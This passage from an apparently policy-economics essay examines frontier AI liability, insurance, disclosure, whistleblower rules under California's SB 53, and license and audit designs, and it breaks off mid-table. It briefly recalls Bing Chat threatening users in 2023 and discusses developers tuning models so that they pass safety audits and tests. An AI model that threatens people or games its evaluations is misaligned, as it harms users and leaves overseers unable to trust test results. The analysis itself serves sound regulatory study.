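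A developer could also qualify under the bill by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by reaching a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The EU route would require more than publication, because the EU's rules include a duty to mitigate systemic risks. But a developer could choose whichever route cost it least. The bill stalled, and the Illinois General Assembly sent it back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires audits.

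A better safe harbor would depend on independent checks of what the developer did, and would lapse if the developer had hidden a known danger. It would be only as reliable as those checks, so it would matter more who pays the auditors.

### Proposals to widen liability

The opposite approach is to remove defenses. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models caused any of the following:

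- at least 100 deaths;
- serious injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

The bill adds up harm over twelve months, except for harm to infrastructure, so many small incidents could count together, unlike under SB 53. Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the whole amount and could then recover shares from the others. A developer that released a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The bill would also void contracts that make customers cover the developer's liability.

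These provisions would solve much of the problem of proof but little of the judgment-proof problem. The bill does not require insurance or minimum assets, and it excludes passive investors, so a developer with $20 billion would still value the precaution at $100 million. Shared liability would help if one of several developers behind a model was much richer than the others.

Geistfeld raises a different objection to strict liability for businesses. Many victims already have health or other insurance, and customers pay higher prices to insure the same losses again through the company's liability policy. Strict liability could therefore leave customers worse off unless it improves safety enough to compensate. The argument is stronger for everyday injuries to customers than for catastrophes, where existing policies may not pay and the victims may never have bought the product.

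Friedman's proposal addresses the judgment-proof problem directly by making other frontier developers cover whatever the responsible developer can't pay after a catastrophe, with riskier companies paying more. If five developers each had $20 billion, together they could pay for the whole $100 billion accident. Each of the other four would save an expected $100 million a year if the risky developer took its precaution, so they would have a strong reason to watch it and perhaps to help pay for its safety work.

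Each of the four might also rely on the others to do the monitoring, as in the earlier free-riding example, and a developer may not want its competitors to examine its unreleased models. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue, but these measure a developer's size better than its care. Friedman's main safeguard against recklessness is that the others would pay only after the responsible developer had exhausted its own assets. The developer would lose no less than it does now, so its own incentive to be careful would not weaken, but it would strengthen only through pressure from the others.

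Other reforms extend product liability. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* describes a federal bill that would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue developers over defective design or failure to warn. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but they don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can ease this burden by ordering companies to disclose evidence and presuming a defect if they refuse. The directive covers harm to individuals, such as injury and damage to personal property, but many losses suffered by businesses and governments are left to other laws.

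### How insurance changes the incentive to take care

Liability insurance replaces a small chance of a huge loss with a yearly premium. If the insurer can see how careful the developer is and adjusts the premium to match, being careful saves the developer money every year, even if it could never pay for a catastrophe itself. But insurance may make the developer less careful if the insurer can't see this.

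The table shows how much the precaution is worth each year to the developer with $20 billion of assets. It assumes that premiums equal expected claims and ignores their small effect on the developer's assets. The precaution is worth $500 million to society.

| Insurance against the $100 billion accident | Insurer sees care and prices it | Insurer cannot see care |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $100 million |
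| $20 billion | $200 million | $100 million |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $0 |

Full cover gives the developer exactly the right incentive to take care if the premium reflects that care, but no incentive if the premium is fixed, because the insurer then pays for everything whatever the developer does. With a fixed premium, partial cover weakens the incentive less, because the accident would still bankrupt the developer. However, the $20 billion policy would pay the whole bill for any accident that costs no more than that, so a developer with a fixed premium would again have no financial reason to prevent one.

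The developer wouldn't buy full cover voluntarily, so the state would have to require it. Even with the precaution, the premium would be $500 million a year, while an uninsured and careless developer expects to lose only $200 million. Shavell proved in 1986 that a company in this position buys no insurance if it is not risk-averse.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) discusses an alternative to insurance, which is to require a company to own a minimum amount of assets before it may take part in a risky activity. This does not weaken care in the way that insurance can, so it may be better when insurers cannot observe what a company does. But it excludes small companies whose products would do more good than harm. In AI, that would also strengthen the largest developers' hold on the market.

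An insurer has much the same problem as a regulator in judging how careful a developer is when it can't see everything the developer does. Its advantages are that it loses its own money if it is wrong, can refuse cover, and can write inspections into the contract. It may also refuse to pay a claim if the developer broke the contract's terms, which gives the developer a reason to follow them.

### What insurers cover now

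Trout's survey of the market in December 2025 found that AI developers had some relevant cover from ordinary business policies. Technology errors-and-omissions insurance might pay if a badly built agent gave a customer wrong information. General liability insurance might pay if a model built into a physical product injured someone, and a few cyber policies might pay if AI-written code created a security hole.

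Few of these policies mentioned AI, so insurers could dispute some claims, although courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favor. Brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen until then, such as false statements and copyright violations, but insurers were starting to add AI exclusions.

The gap was much larger for catastrophes. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies excluded warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. These exclusions overlap heavily with the events that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent. Policies also limited the payment for any single claim.

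Commercial insurance is also limited. Trout estimates that the largest combinations of policies for one company cover about $20 billion. If a developer bought that much coverage and the insurer could observe its care perfectly, the precaution in the table would be worth $200 million to the developer. This would close only a quarter of the gap between the developer's incentive and society's.

In practice, a frontier developer could not get nearly that much. Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, and Trout expects the market to fail beyond roughly $500 million. If the chance of a claim were 1% a year, those premiums would be at least six times the expected loss. A developer whose premium mostly reflects the insurer's uncertainty gets little reward for a precaution unless it can prove that the precaution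 works.

### When insurers reduce harm

Insurers have sometimes made their customers safer and sometimes made things worse. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in the subject, tries to explain the difference.

Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums based on the results. Car insurers funded research into safer vehicles and published crashworthiness ratings. In a recent American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for possible discounts became 30% safer. These drivers had volunteered and were already safer than average, so compulsory monitoring might have a different effect.

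In cybersecurity, by contrast, insurers have hired lawyers who help companies keep damaging findings out of court. Insurers covering workplace discrimination have coached employers more on avoiding lawsuits than on treating staff fairly. Liability insurers can save money by reducing either harm or the chance that a customer has to pay for it, and reducing that chance is sometimes cheaper. Helping customers avoid liability in this way is another kind of evidence effort.

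From cases like these, Trout concludes that insurance is most likely to reduce harm under these conditions:

- Companies were taking too little care beforehand, so there is something to correct.
- Liability is clear and strict, which leaves less to gain from legal maneuvering.
- The insurer specializes in the industry, or the insured companies own it together as a mutual.
- A few large policies cover severe accidents, so that a loss would hurt the insurer and inspections are worth their cost.
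- Insurers don't lose the benefits of their safety research to competitors.

Evidence from pollution insurance is consistent with the point about severity. In studies Trout reviews, insurance for frequent, minor pollution had weak effects or sometimes increased it, while insurance for rare, serious accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, appeared to reduce harm.

Frontier AI meets only some of these conditions. There are few developers, and the possible losses are severe. But liability is unsettled, the technology changes quickly, and there is no history of catastrophic losses on which to base premiums. Insurers have handled some rare risks, such as nuclear accidents, reasonably well once they knew what to look for, but they did badly with terrorism before 2001 because they had not thought of it at all. Deliberate misuse is even harder to insure against, because criminals adapt to the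 safeguards insurers require.

### Making developers buy cover

Trout warns that a badly designed requirement would do little. If many companies had to carry about $100 million of cover for a wide range of AI harms, insurers could compete on price, exclude catastrophes and learn about the risk from claims as they came in. The largest developers could use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. The money would stay within the company, so no outsider would have a new reason to examine the company closely.

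Trout's alternative would require only the few leading developers to buy insurance, and only for named catastrophes, which policies could not exclude. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer, and could not use a captive insurer that it owned itself. Since the market probably wouldn't supply this cover, the government would encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer, and would threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly if the developers didn't form one.

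The premium alone would not change much. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.5% would reduce expected claims on a $2 billion policy by $10 million a year, while the developer in the example undervalues the precaution by $400 million. Trout accepts that insurance would do little about the judgment-proof problem at the largest companies. The case for the proposal depends on the other things a specialized insurer would do, such as inspecting developers, refusing to cover unsafe ones and funding research that all developers would use.

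A mutual would have better access to technical knowledge than an ordinary insurer, because developers could lend it their engineers. But its owners would be the companies it was supposed to restrain. They would want to prevent a rival's accident from draining their shared fund, but they might also want to keep safety standards affordable. Under negligence, courts look to industry practice, so a single insurer for the whole industry could save money by keeping that practice undemanding. This is one reason Trout prefers strict liability.

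Some risks are too large for any private insurer. In 2024, Trout proposed that the government cover them and charge developers a compulsory fee for each training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk. Victims could then be compensated even if their losses exceeded the developer's assets, unless the catastrophe also destroyed the government's ability to pay.

The fee would need to depend on how careful each developer is. American nuclear operators once paid the government for similar protection based on each plant's maximum power output, so the fee gave them no reason to run a plant more safely. Trout recommends basing the AI fee partly on the computing power used in training. Two developers that used the same amount could pay the same fee even if one was far more careful, unless the experts knew enough about each company to recognize the difference.

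## What can disclosure do, and when does it fail?

An insurer or a regulator can reward care only if it can tell careful developers from careless ones. Disclosure is the easiest way to find out, because a developer only has to reveal what it already knows. According to one argument in economics, the law may not need to require disclosure, because careful companies will disclose by choice and so expose the others.

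### Why silence can be bad news

Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) both made this argument. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that any product information a salesman withholds is unfavorable. Suppose three developers sell similar models that differ in safety. If customers knew how safe each model was, they would pay $90 million a year for the safest, $60 million for the middle one and $30 million for the least safe. If all three developers stay silent, customers pay each the average of $60 million.

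| Who has disclosed | What a silent developer earns | Who gains by disclosing next |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $60 million | The safest, which would earn $90 million |
| The safest | $45 million | The middle one, which would earn $60 million |
| The safest and the middle one | $30 million | Nobody |

Each disclosure makes customers think worse of the developers that stay silent. Every developer except the least safe therefore discloses, and customers can infer from its silence how safe that one is, a process economists call unraveling.

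Unraveling is often incomplete even in ordinary markets. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) summarizes research finding that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and middling ones the most likely. Restaurants with the best hygiene ratings also kept quiet about them, while those rated slightly lower disclosed theirs to stand out from worse ones. Silence isn't always a bad sign, because a company with a strong reputation may feel no need to disclose.

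### Which assumptions fail for AI safety

Unraveling requires claims that customers can check. If customers can't check them, all three developers will say they are the safest, customers will ignore the claims, and each developer will earn $60 million. An independent audit can help if the auditor is reliable.

Disclosure also has to be cheap. If publishing the evidence costs $20 million, perhaps because it helps rivals or invites lawsuits, the safest developer still discloses but the middle one doesn't, because it would gain only $15 million.

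Customers must know that the developer has something to disclose. Suppose they think there is an even chance that any developer never ran the relevant test. A silent developer may then be an untested one of average safety, or the least safe one hiding a bad result. Customers would pay it

(1/2 × $60 million + 1/6 × $30 million) / (1/2 + 1/6) = $52.5 million

The least safe developer therefore earns $22.5 million more than it would if customers knew its result. Requiring developers to say truthfully which tests they had run would remove this advantage, even if they did not have to publish their scores.

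Disclosure works only if readers understand it, which is hard when the subject is a model's ability to help design a pathogen. But the most damaging failure for catastrophic risk is that customers bear little of the harm. If they bear a tenth of it, they might pay $63 million, $60 million and $57 million for the three models. The safest developer would gain $3 million by disclosing, so if disclosure cost $5 million, none of the three would disclose.

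Mandatory disclosure would end that silence, but being the safest would still earn a developer only $3 million more than being average. The information changes the developer's incentive only if somebody other than the customer, such as a regulator, court or insurer, acts on it.

### Explanations aimed at the conflict of interest

The information a regulator should ask for depends on how it plans to use it. The economists Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess modeled this problem with a regulator and a lender. The lender's algorithm is too complicated for the regulator to understand fully, so the regulator sees a simplified explanation, which is a straight-line approximation of the lender's scores based on a few facts about each borrower.

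The regulator chooses the facts and sets how much weight each may have in that approximation. The lender then builds the most accurate model it can within those limits. The resulting score for a borrower *x* is

score(x) = x_S × β + r(x)

Here x_S is the short list of facts, β is the weights the regulator sets, and r(x) is the rest of the lender's preferred model, which the regulator can't control.

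Blattner and colleagues proved that when a lender and a regulator want different scores for the same borrowers, a targeted explanation is better for the regulator than a general one. A general explanation uses the facts that best summarize the scores, while a targeted one uses the facts that best predict where the lender's preferred score differs from the regulator's.

They illustrate the difference with a company that lets a manager choose how to screen job applicants. Half of the applicants have a college degree and 30% have a gap in their résumé. If both facts matter equally for predicting performance, the degree explains more of the variation in scores, so a general explanation would report how the manager uses degrees. But suppose the company and the manager agree about degrees and disagree about how to treat gaps, which may be more common among women. The general explanation would then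 omit the one fact they disagree about.

Blattner and colleagues tested the idea on credit records of about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex models used 518 variables to predict repayment, and each explanation used five. In one test, the regulator wanted smaller differences between minority applicants and others. The table shows the results if the lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85%.

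| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates, in percentage points | Average squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, with no restriction | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple and fully transparent | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, with a general explanation | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with a targeted explanation | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The targeted explanation almost eliminated the gap, with slightly less accuracy than the general one. Forcing the lender to use a simple model was worse than either explanation on both the gap and accuracy, which is a reason not to demand full transparency for its own sake.

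In another test, the regulator cared about how well the scores would predict repayment in a downturn. The general explanation closed about 81% of the gap between the lender's preferred model and the regulator's, and the targeted one closed about 84%, so targeting added little. Both tests were simulations on real credit records, and the downturn was invented. They also assumed the explanation was honest and the regulator knew where its interests differed from the lender's.

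For frontier AI, the regulator knows roughly where a developer's interests diverge from the public's, because a developer has the least reason to prevent harm to people who aren't its customers. A general safety score may mostly reflect behavior that customers notice and already pay for. A targeted disclosure would cover how often the safeguards against weapons development fail, who could steal the model's weights, and what the company's AI agents can access during internal tests.

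The timing of disclosure also matters. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) distinguish checks before training, between training and deployment, and after deployment. A transparency report published at release comes too late for an accident like the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened while OpenAI was still testing.

### Error patterns and claims of secrecy

Companies usually say they keep an algorithm secret because disclosure would let people game it and would give trade secrets to competitors. Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argued in a 2026 law review article that both reasons can be sound but can also hide self-serving conduct. They treat organizations that make important decisions by algorithm as agents of the public. Such an organization loses money and discretion when it discloses a flaw, while most of the benefit goes to other people, so it will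 tend to exaggerate the dangers of disclosure.

Their remedy starts with the pattern of a system's errors, which a company can publish without revealing how the system works. If a hiring algorithm rarely rejects good candidates or accepts bad ones, and this holds for every group, outsiders have little reason to suspect its designer. If both kinds of error are frequent, the company should justify them. Large differences between groups, or a strong imbalance between the two kinds of error, should create a rebuttable presumption in favor of fuller disclosure. An overall error rate can conceal differences between groups. In Cofone and Strandburg's example, a system is 90% accurate overall but 97% accurate for one group and 65% accurate for another.

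A company could disclose more without making everything public. It could give sensitive details to an oversight body and a summary to everyone else, or disclose in stages as suspicion grows.

This method suits hiring and lending better than catastrophic risk, because it requires a way to tell which decisions were wrong. It could still work for the filters that stop a model from answering dangerous requests. A filter can block a harmless request, which annoys a customer, or let a dangerous one through, which may hurt someone else. A developer that blocks one harmless request in 10,000 but misses one dangerous request in five may be favoring its customers. But it may have a good defense, since harmless requests are vastly more common, so the presumption should be rebuttable.

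California's SB 53 gives considerable weight to developers' secrecy claims. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), officials must consider the risk to a developer's trade secrets before sharing an incident report with the legislature or another agency. The state's yearly summary of incidents must also omit anything that would compromise those secrets. The summary can inform future rules, but because it is anonymized, customers and insurers can't tell which developer had the incidents, and a careless company won't lose business because of it.

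### How much developers disclose

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of openness. The indicators cover how a company built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. The researchers ask each company for a report, collect public information on some companies that don't provide one, and let companies respond to their scores.

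The third edition of the index, published in December 2025, reported an average score of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

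IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that neither company shared anything about its models' risks or how it reduces them.

The fall is partly because the researchers replaced many indicators and raised the standard for others. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but none of them in 2025, although its overall score remained high. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

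The largest American developers bunched in the middle, whereas unraveling would predict that every company but the worst opens up. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did much better, and the gap was widest for information about how they built their models. That fits the theory, since business customers may share the legal risk if there is a problem with a model's training data, though no buyer has a similar stake in preventing a pandemic.

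Companies did disclose test results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with those tests, so readers couldn't tell how much of a good score came from memorization.

The scores measure openness rather than safety. They predate SB 53, which took effect the following month, and they cover models that are now well out of date, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. The *AI Safety Index* of summer 2026 is more recent, but it grades safety practices together with disclosure, so comparing it with the earlier scores can't show whether SB 53 has made companies more open.

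Companies have begun to publish some information that these indexes capture poorly. In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models that it had disrupted, including a system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, use the report to argue that companies should first decide who will read a disclosure and what decision it should inform. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes disclosure recommendations and is a client of Allison-Hope's. Their advice is still sensible, because a list of misuse cases helps a rival's security team much more than an index score of 41 does.

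### Learning what to regulate

Disclosure may show legislators what to require later, even if it does little to change developers' behavior now. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes this argument against people who want strong evidence of harm before governments regulate. Developers hold much of that evidence and release it selectively. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Legislators who wait for proof may therefore be waiting for documents that no company has a reason to release.

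Casper and colleagues separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that uncertainty is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, and list 15 goals for rules that would produce evidence. Their opponents disagree with them less than this argument suggests. In a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticize at length, 17 researchers reserve their high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy and themselves call for incident reporting.

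The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others takes a similar view of SB 53. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which regulators who act early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53's mix of company disclosure and public checks is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. How well this works will depend on decisions California is still making, such as how detailed a safety framework must be and which incident reports officials should examine first.

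Stricter proposals followed within about a year in both California and Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. But it is hard to credit SB 53's reports for this, because the Hugging Face intrusion probably did more to persuade legislators, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose it.

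The main objection to disclosure is that required reports turn into routine paperwork. Lawyers find wording that regulators accept, and every company copies it. The reports then no longer help readers tell careful developers from careless ones, and they take up staff time that could have gone to testing models. The transparency index offers some support for this objection. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they prepared their own reports and worked with the researchers to revise them, so a high score partly reflects effort spent on the index.

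The same index also shows that requests for information can prompt disclosure. In 2024, when the researchers first asked companies for reports, the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The bigger danger is probably repetition, which a regulator could reduce by replacing any question that all developers answer alike. It could also rely more on accounts of particular incidents, which are harder to write from a template than a description of the company's approach to risk.

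Even dull reports can matter later, because a court can hold a company to a promise it published. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies. But a company worried about lawsuits may write down less.

### Information from employees

The developer decides what to write in all the disclosures discussed so far. Its employees may know that a report is false or that managers ignored a warning, and if the law protects them from retaliation, they can tell the state.

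SB 53 protects some employees more than others, and critics and supporters disagree about how serious this is. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, published by the San Francisco Public Press, that early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The California Assembly's July 2025 analysis still described protections for employees and contractors, but amendments in early September narrowed the new protections to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents."

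SB 53 gives whistleblowers real but incomplete protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California already protected every employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, and that SB 53 created many new duties that companies could violate. An engineer in any department is therefore protected when reporting that the company misled the public about catastrophic risk, hid an incident or broke its own safety framework. When a danger breaks no law, SB 53 protects only a narrower group of employees who report it, and only if the danger meets the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. An employee who expects such a danger to cause 40 deaths would not be protected.

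Suppose 20 employees know about a lawful but catastrophic danger, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it if protected and a 1% chance if not.

| Who has protection | Chance that at least one person reports |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 18% |
| 5 of the 20 | 33% |
| All 20 | 64% |

A developer could lower these chances by telling fewer people, which would also leave fewer people able to fix the problem.

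Leaving contractors and outside evaluators without whistleblower protection may be the more serious omission. AI companies often use contractors to look for dangerous behavior in their models, and Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* argues that independent evaluators are the best placed to oversee models because they don't face the same conflicts as insiders. This somewhat overstates the independence of evaluators who need the developer to invite them back, but their dependence on the developer also makes protection more valuable to them.

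The penalties are weak too. LawAI puts the fine for retaliation at up to $10,000, a hundredth of the maximum for other violations of SB 53. It expects lawsuits by employees to deter companies more, since a court could award damages and order the company to stop. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, however, finds the remedies ambiguous and predicts long, expensive litigation over what an employee can recover.

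Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to whoever made a report, and brief the board every quarter. The briefings would make it harder for directors to claim they hadn't been told. A report made outside the company may prompt no action if the danger is lawful, because the Attorney General, according to LawAI, has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation. The public may not hear of it either, since California's *SB 53* exempts these reports from public records requests. That secrecy protects the employee, but it also prevents outsiders from counting how often the system works.

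## Can rules draw out what developers know about risk?

Disclosure laws rely on developers and their employees to tell the state what they know. A regulator can also learn by writing two sets of rules and letting each developer pick one, because a developer that knows its model is safe may pick differently from one that knows its model is risky.

The idea comes from the regulation of monopolies. In 1982, David Baron and Roger Myerson studied a regulator that sets a monopolist's price and subsidy without knowing its costs. If reporting higher costs brings a higher price, the company will exaggerate its costs. They designed a schedule of prices and subsidies under which the company does best by reporting the truth, although the regulator has to leave low-cost companies with extra profit. In 1986, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole added a second unknown, how hard the company works to cut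 costs. In their model, the regulator offers a menu of contracts. A company that can cut costs easily takes a fixed payment and keeps what it saves, while a less efficient company takes a contract that reimburses more of its costs.

The economist Roland Fryer proposes using menus of this kind for AI. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, he argues that a regulator often can't observe a developer's true costs, motives or daily conduct, and that developers take advantage of this. He also describes working with companies that dropped hiring algorithms because of the legal risk, even though the algorithms were better than people alone at choosing on merit. He doesn't name the companies, so this is weak evidence about how much harm blunt rules do, but the case for menus doesn't depend on it.

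### A choice between liability and an audit

Suppose a regulator lets each developer choose between full liability for any harm and an audited track that replaces liability. The audited track costs $2 million, plus a penalty of $150 million if the auditor flags the model as dangerous. Auditors flag 80% of risky developers and mistakenly flag 5% of safe ones. The figures are illustrative.

| | Expected cost of full liability | Expected cost of the audited track |
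|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | $10 million | $2 million + 5% × $150 million = $9.5 million |
| Risky developer | $100 million | $2 million + 80% × $150 million = $122 million |

The safe developer picks the audit and the risky one picks liability, so each reveals what it knows without the regulator asking. The audited track resembles a safe harbor, but the penalty keeps the risky developer out. Without the penalty, the track would cost only the $2 million, and both developers would take it.

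The separation is fragile. If the risky developer tunes its model to the audit and cuts the detection rate below about 65%, the audited track costs it less than $100 million, so it joins the safe developer there. If auditors wrongly flag 6% of safe developers instead of 5%, the safe developer's expected cost rises to $11 million, so it moves to liability. In either case, both developers make the same choice, and the regulator learns nothing from it.

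The regulator can adjust the penalty, but only so far. The penalty must be high enough to keep the risky developer out and low enough to keep the safe one in, which is possible only if

detection rate / false alarm rate > (100 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 12.25

An audit therefore has to flag risky developers more than twelve times as often as safe ones. The audit in the example flags them 16 times as often. In the earlier discussion of signals, careless developers failed the safety test only twice as often as careful ones (40% against 20%), so no penalty would make a menu built on that test work. A menu can reveal hidden information only if the regulator already has a very good audit.

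The regulator must also resist the temptation to send extra inspectors to developers once they have chosen liability. If those inspections cost the risky developer another $25 million, liability would cost it $125 million in total, and it would choose the audited track instead. The example also assumes that developers can pay what they owe, which they could not do after the largest accidents.

A developer's choice from a menu reveals what it believes about its model's risk, and that belief may be wrong. A developer that sincerely thinks its risky model is safe will choose the audited track, expecting to pay $9.5 million. The regulator can't learn of the risk from that choice, but the auditor will still catch the developer four times in five, so the audit protects the public from the developer's mistake.

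### Licenses as bets

A regulator can offer a finer choice by letting developers bet on their own test results. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) developed this idea for drug approval, where a company usually knows more than the regulator about whether its drug works.

In the paper's opening example, a company pays $10 million for a clinical trial that an ineffective drug passes 5% of the time and an effective one passes 80% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to earn only $5 million from the trial, less than it costs, so it doesn't run it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to earn $50 million from the same trial, so it runs it. If there are also 20 times as many ineffective drugs as effective ones, 56% of approved drugs will be ineffective.

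To deter bad products, the regulator therefore has to link the prize to the strength of the evidence:

chance that a bad product passes × profit allowed after passing ≤ cost of the trial

If ineffective drugs pass a $10 million trial 5% of the time, the license can allow at most $200 million of profit. At that limit, a company with an ineffective drug expects to earn back only its $10 million, while one with an effective drug expects $160 million. If ineffective drugs passed only 1% of the time, the license could allow up to $1 billion of profit.

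More generally, a license can set a different profit cap for each possible test result. Bates and colleagues prove that bad products are unprofitable exactly when the profit cap in every license on offer equals the cost of the trial multiplied by an *e-value*. An e-value is a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the product is bad. In the example, the score is 20 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and a bad product passes 5% of the time, so its average score is 1.

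The regulator can let the company propose any license that meets this condition. A company with a $100 million market will choose an easier test than one with a $1 billion market, and each will choose the test that best shows its product's strengths. The regulator doesn't need to know the size of the market, the quality of the product, or how many bad products are waiting to apply. Bates and colleagues show that licenses of this kind give the regulator the best worst-case result, because any rule that makes bad products profitable will do damage when nearly all the candidates are bad.

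They then applied the condition to simplified versions of the approval standards at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), assuming that trials cost $50 million. The table shows what a company could expect to gain by testing a placebo.

| Standard for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | If approval is worth $1 billion | If worth $10 billion | If worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
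| Success in two trials | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| Success in one trial, with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | About $0 | $450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.9% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The last standard is looser than the FDA's usual practice, though the agency did approve the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one trial succeeded and another failed. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damaged reputations and insurers that refuse to pay for doubtful drugs, all of which would discourage a company from testing a placebo. The result also depends on the assumed cost of a trial. An earlier analysis by Aleksey Tetenov concluded that a false approval rate of up to 15% would still deter companies with an average drug.

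Frontier AI models can earn far more than their safety tests cost. If a model could earn $10 billion and its tests cost $50 million, the cost of testing would deter a developer who knows the model is dangerous only if such a model passed less than 0.5% of the time. Regulators could relax that requirement by charging a large entry fee, which would increase the loss from failing but also burden small developers.

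A more serious problem is that Bates and colleagues assume companies take no hidden action that affects the result, whereas an AI developer can tune its model to the test. If tuning raises a dangerous model's pass rate from 5% to 20%, a chance at the $200 million license is worth $40 million on average, four times the cost of entry. For the bet to deter developers from entering models they know are dangerous, the regulator must know how often such models pass.

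### Evidence that arrives over time

A developer may also keep testing until it gets a good result. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing each independent test and its developer is allowed up to ten, the model will pass at least once about 40% of the time.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) designs licenses that remove this advantage. The licenses replace the single test with an evidence score that starts at 1 and changes as results come in. For a bad product, the score behaves like the money of a gambler playing a fair or unfavorable game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, no matter how the gambler decides when to stop.

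The regulator can then widen a license in stages. If rⱼ is the reward for reaching evidence level aⱼ, and *C* is the cost of entry, a bad product is unprofitable under every stopping plan if

Σ rⱼ / aⱼ ≤ C

Suppose entry costs $10 million. The regulator could allow $50 million of profit when the score first reaches 10, and another $500 million when it reaches 100. A developer with a dangerous model has at most a 10% chance of earning the $50 million and at most a 1% chance of earning the $500 million. It therefore expects to earn no more than the $10 million entry cost, however it decides when to stop.

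This would suit a model that a developer releases first to a few customers and then to more. It would also address one form of selective reporting, because bad results stay in the score. But it depends on the regulator seeing the whole record. A developer that practiced privately on similar questions before entering would start with a model already tuned to pass.

### Which requirements a license can enforce

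In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask which safety requirements licenses of this kind can enforce. They want every provider that breaks the requirement to stay out of the market because it expects to lose money, and every provider that meets it to enter. The regulator sees only how the model behaves on tests, but the provider knows how likely each result is.

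Their main theorem is that such licenses exist if and only if the set of failing test behaviors is closed and convex. *Closed* means the set includes its boundary, so a model exactly on the threshold fails. *Convex* means a random mixture of failing models must also fail.

A list of separate criteria usually breaks the second condition. Suppose a model must block more than 80% of requests for help with biological weapons and more than 80% of requests for help with cyberattacks.

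| | Biological requests blocked | Cyber requests blocked | Meets both criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 70% | No |
| Model B | 70% | 100% | No |
| Each request goes to A or B at random | 85% | 85% | Yes |

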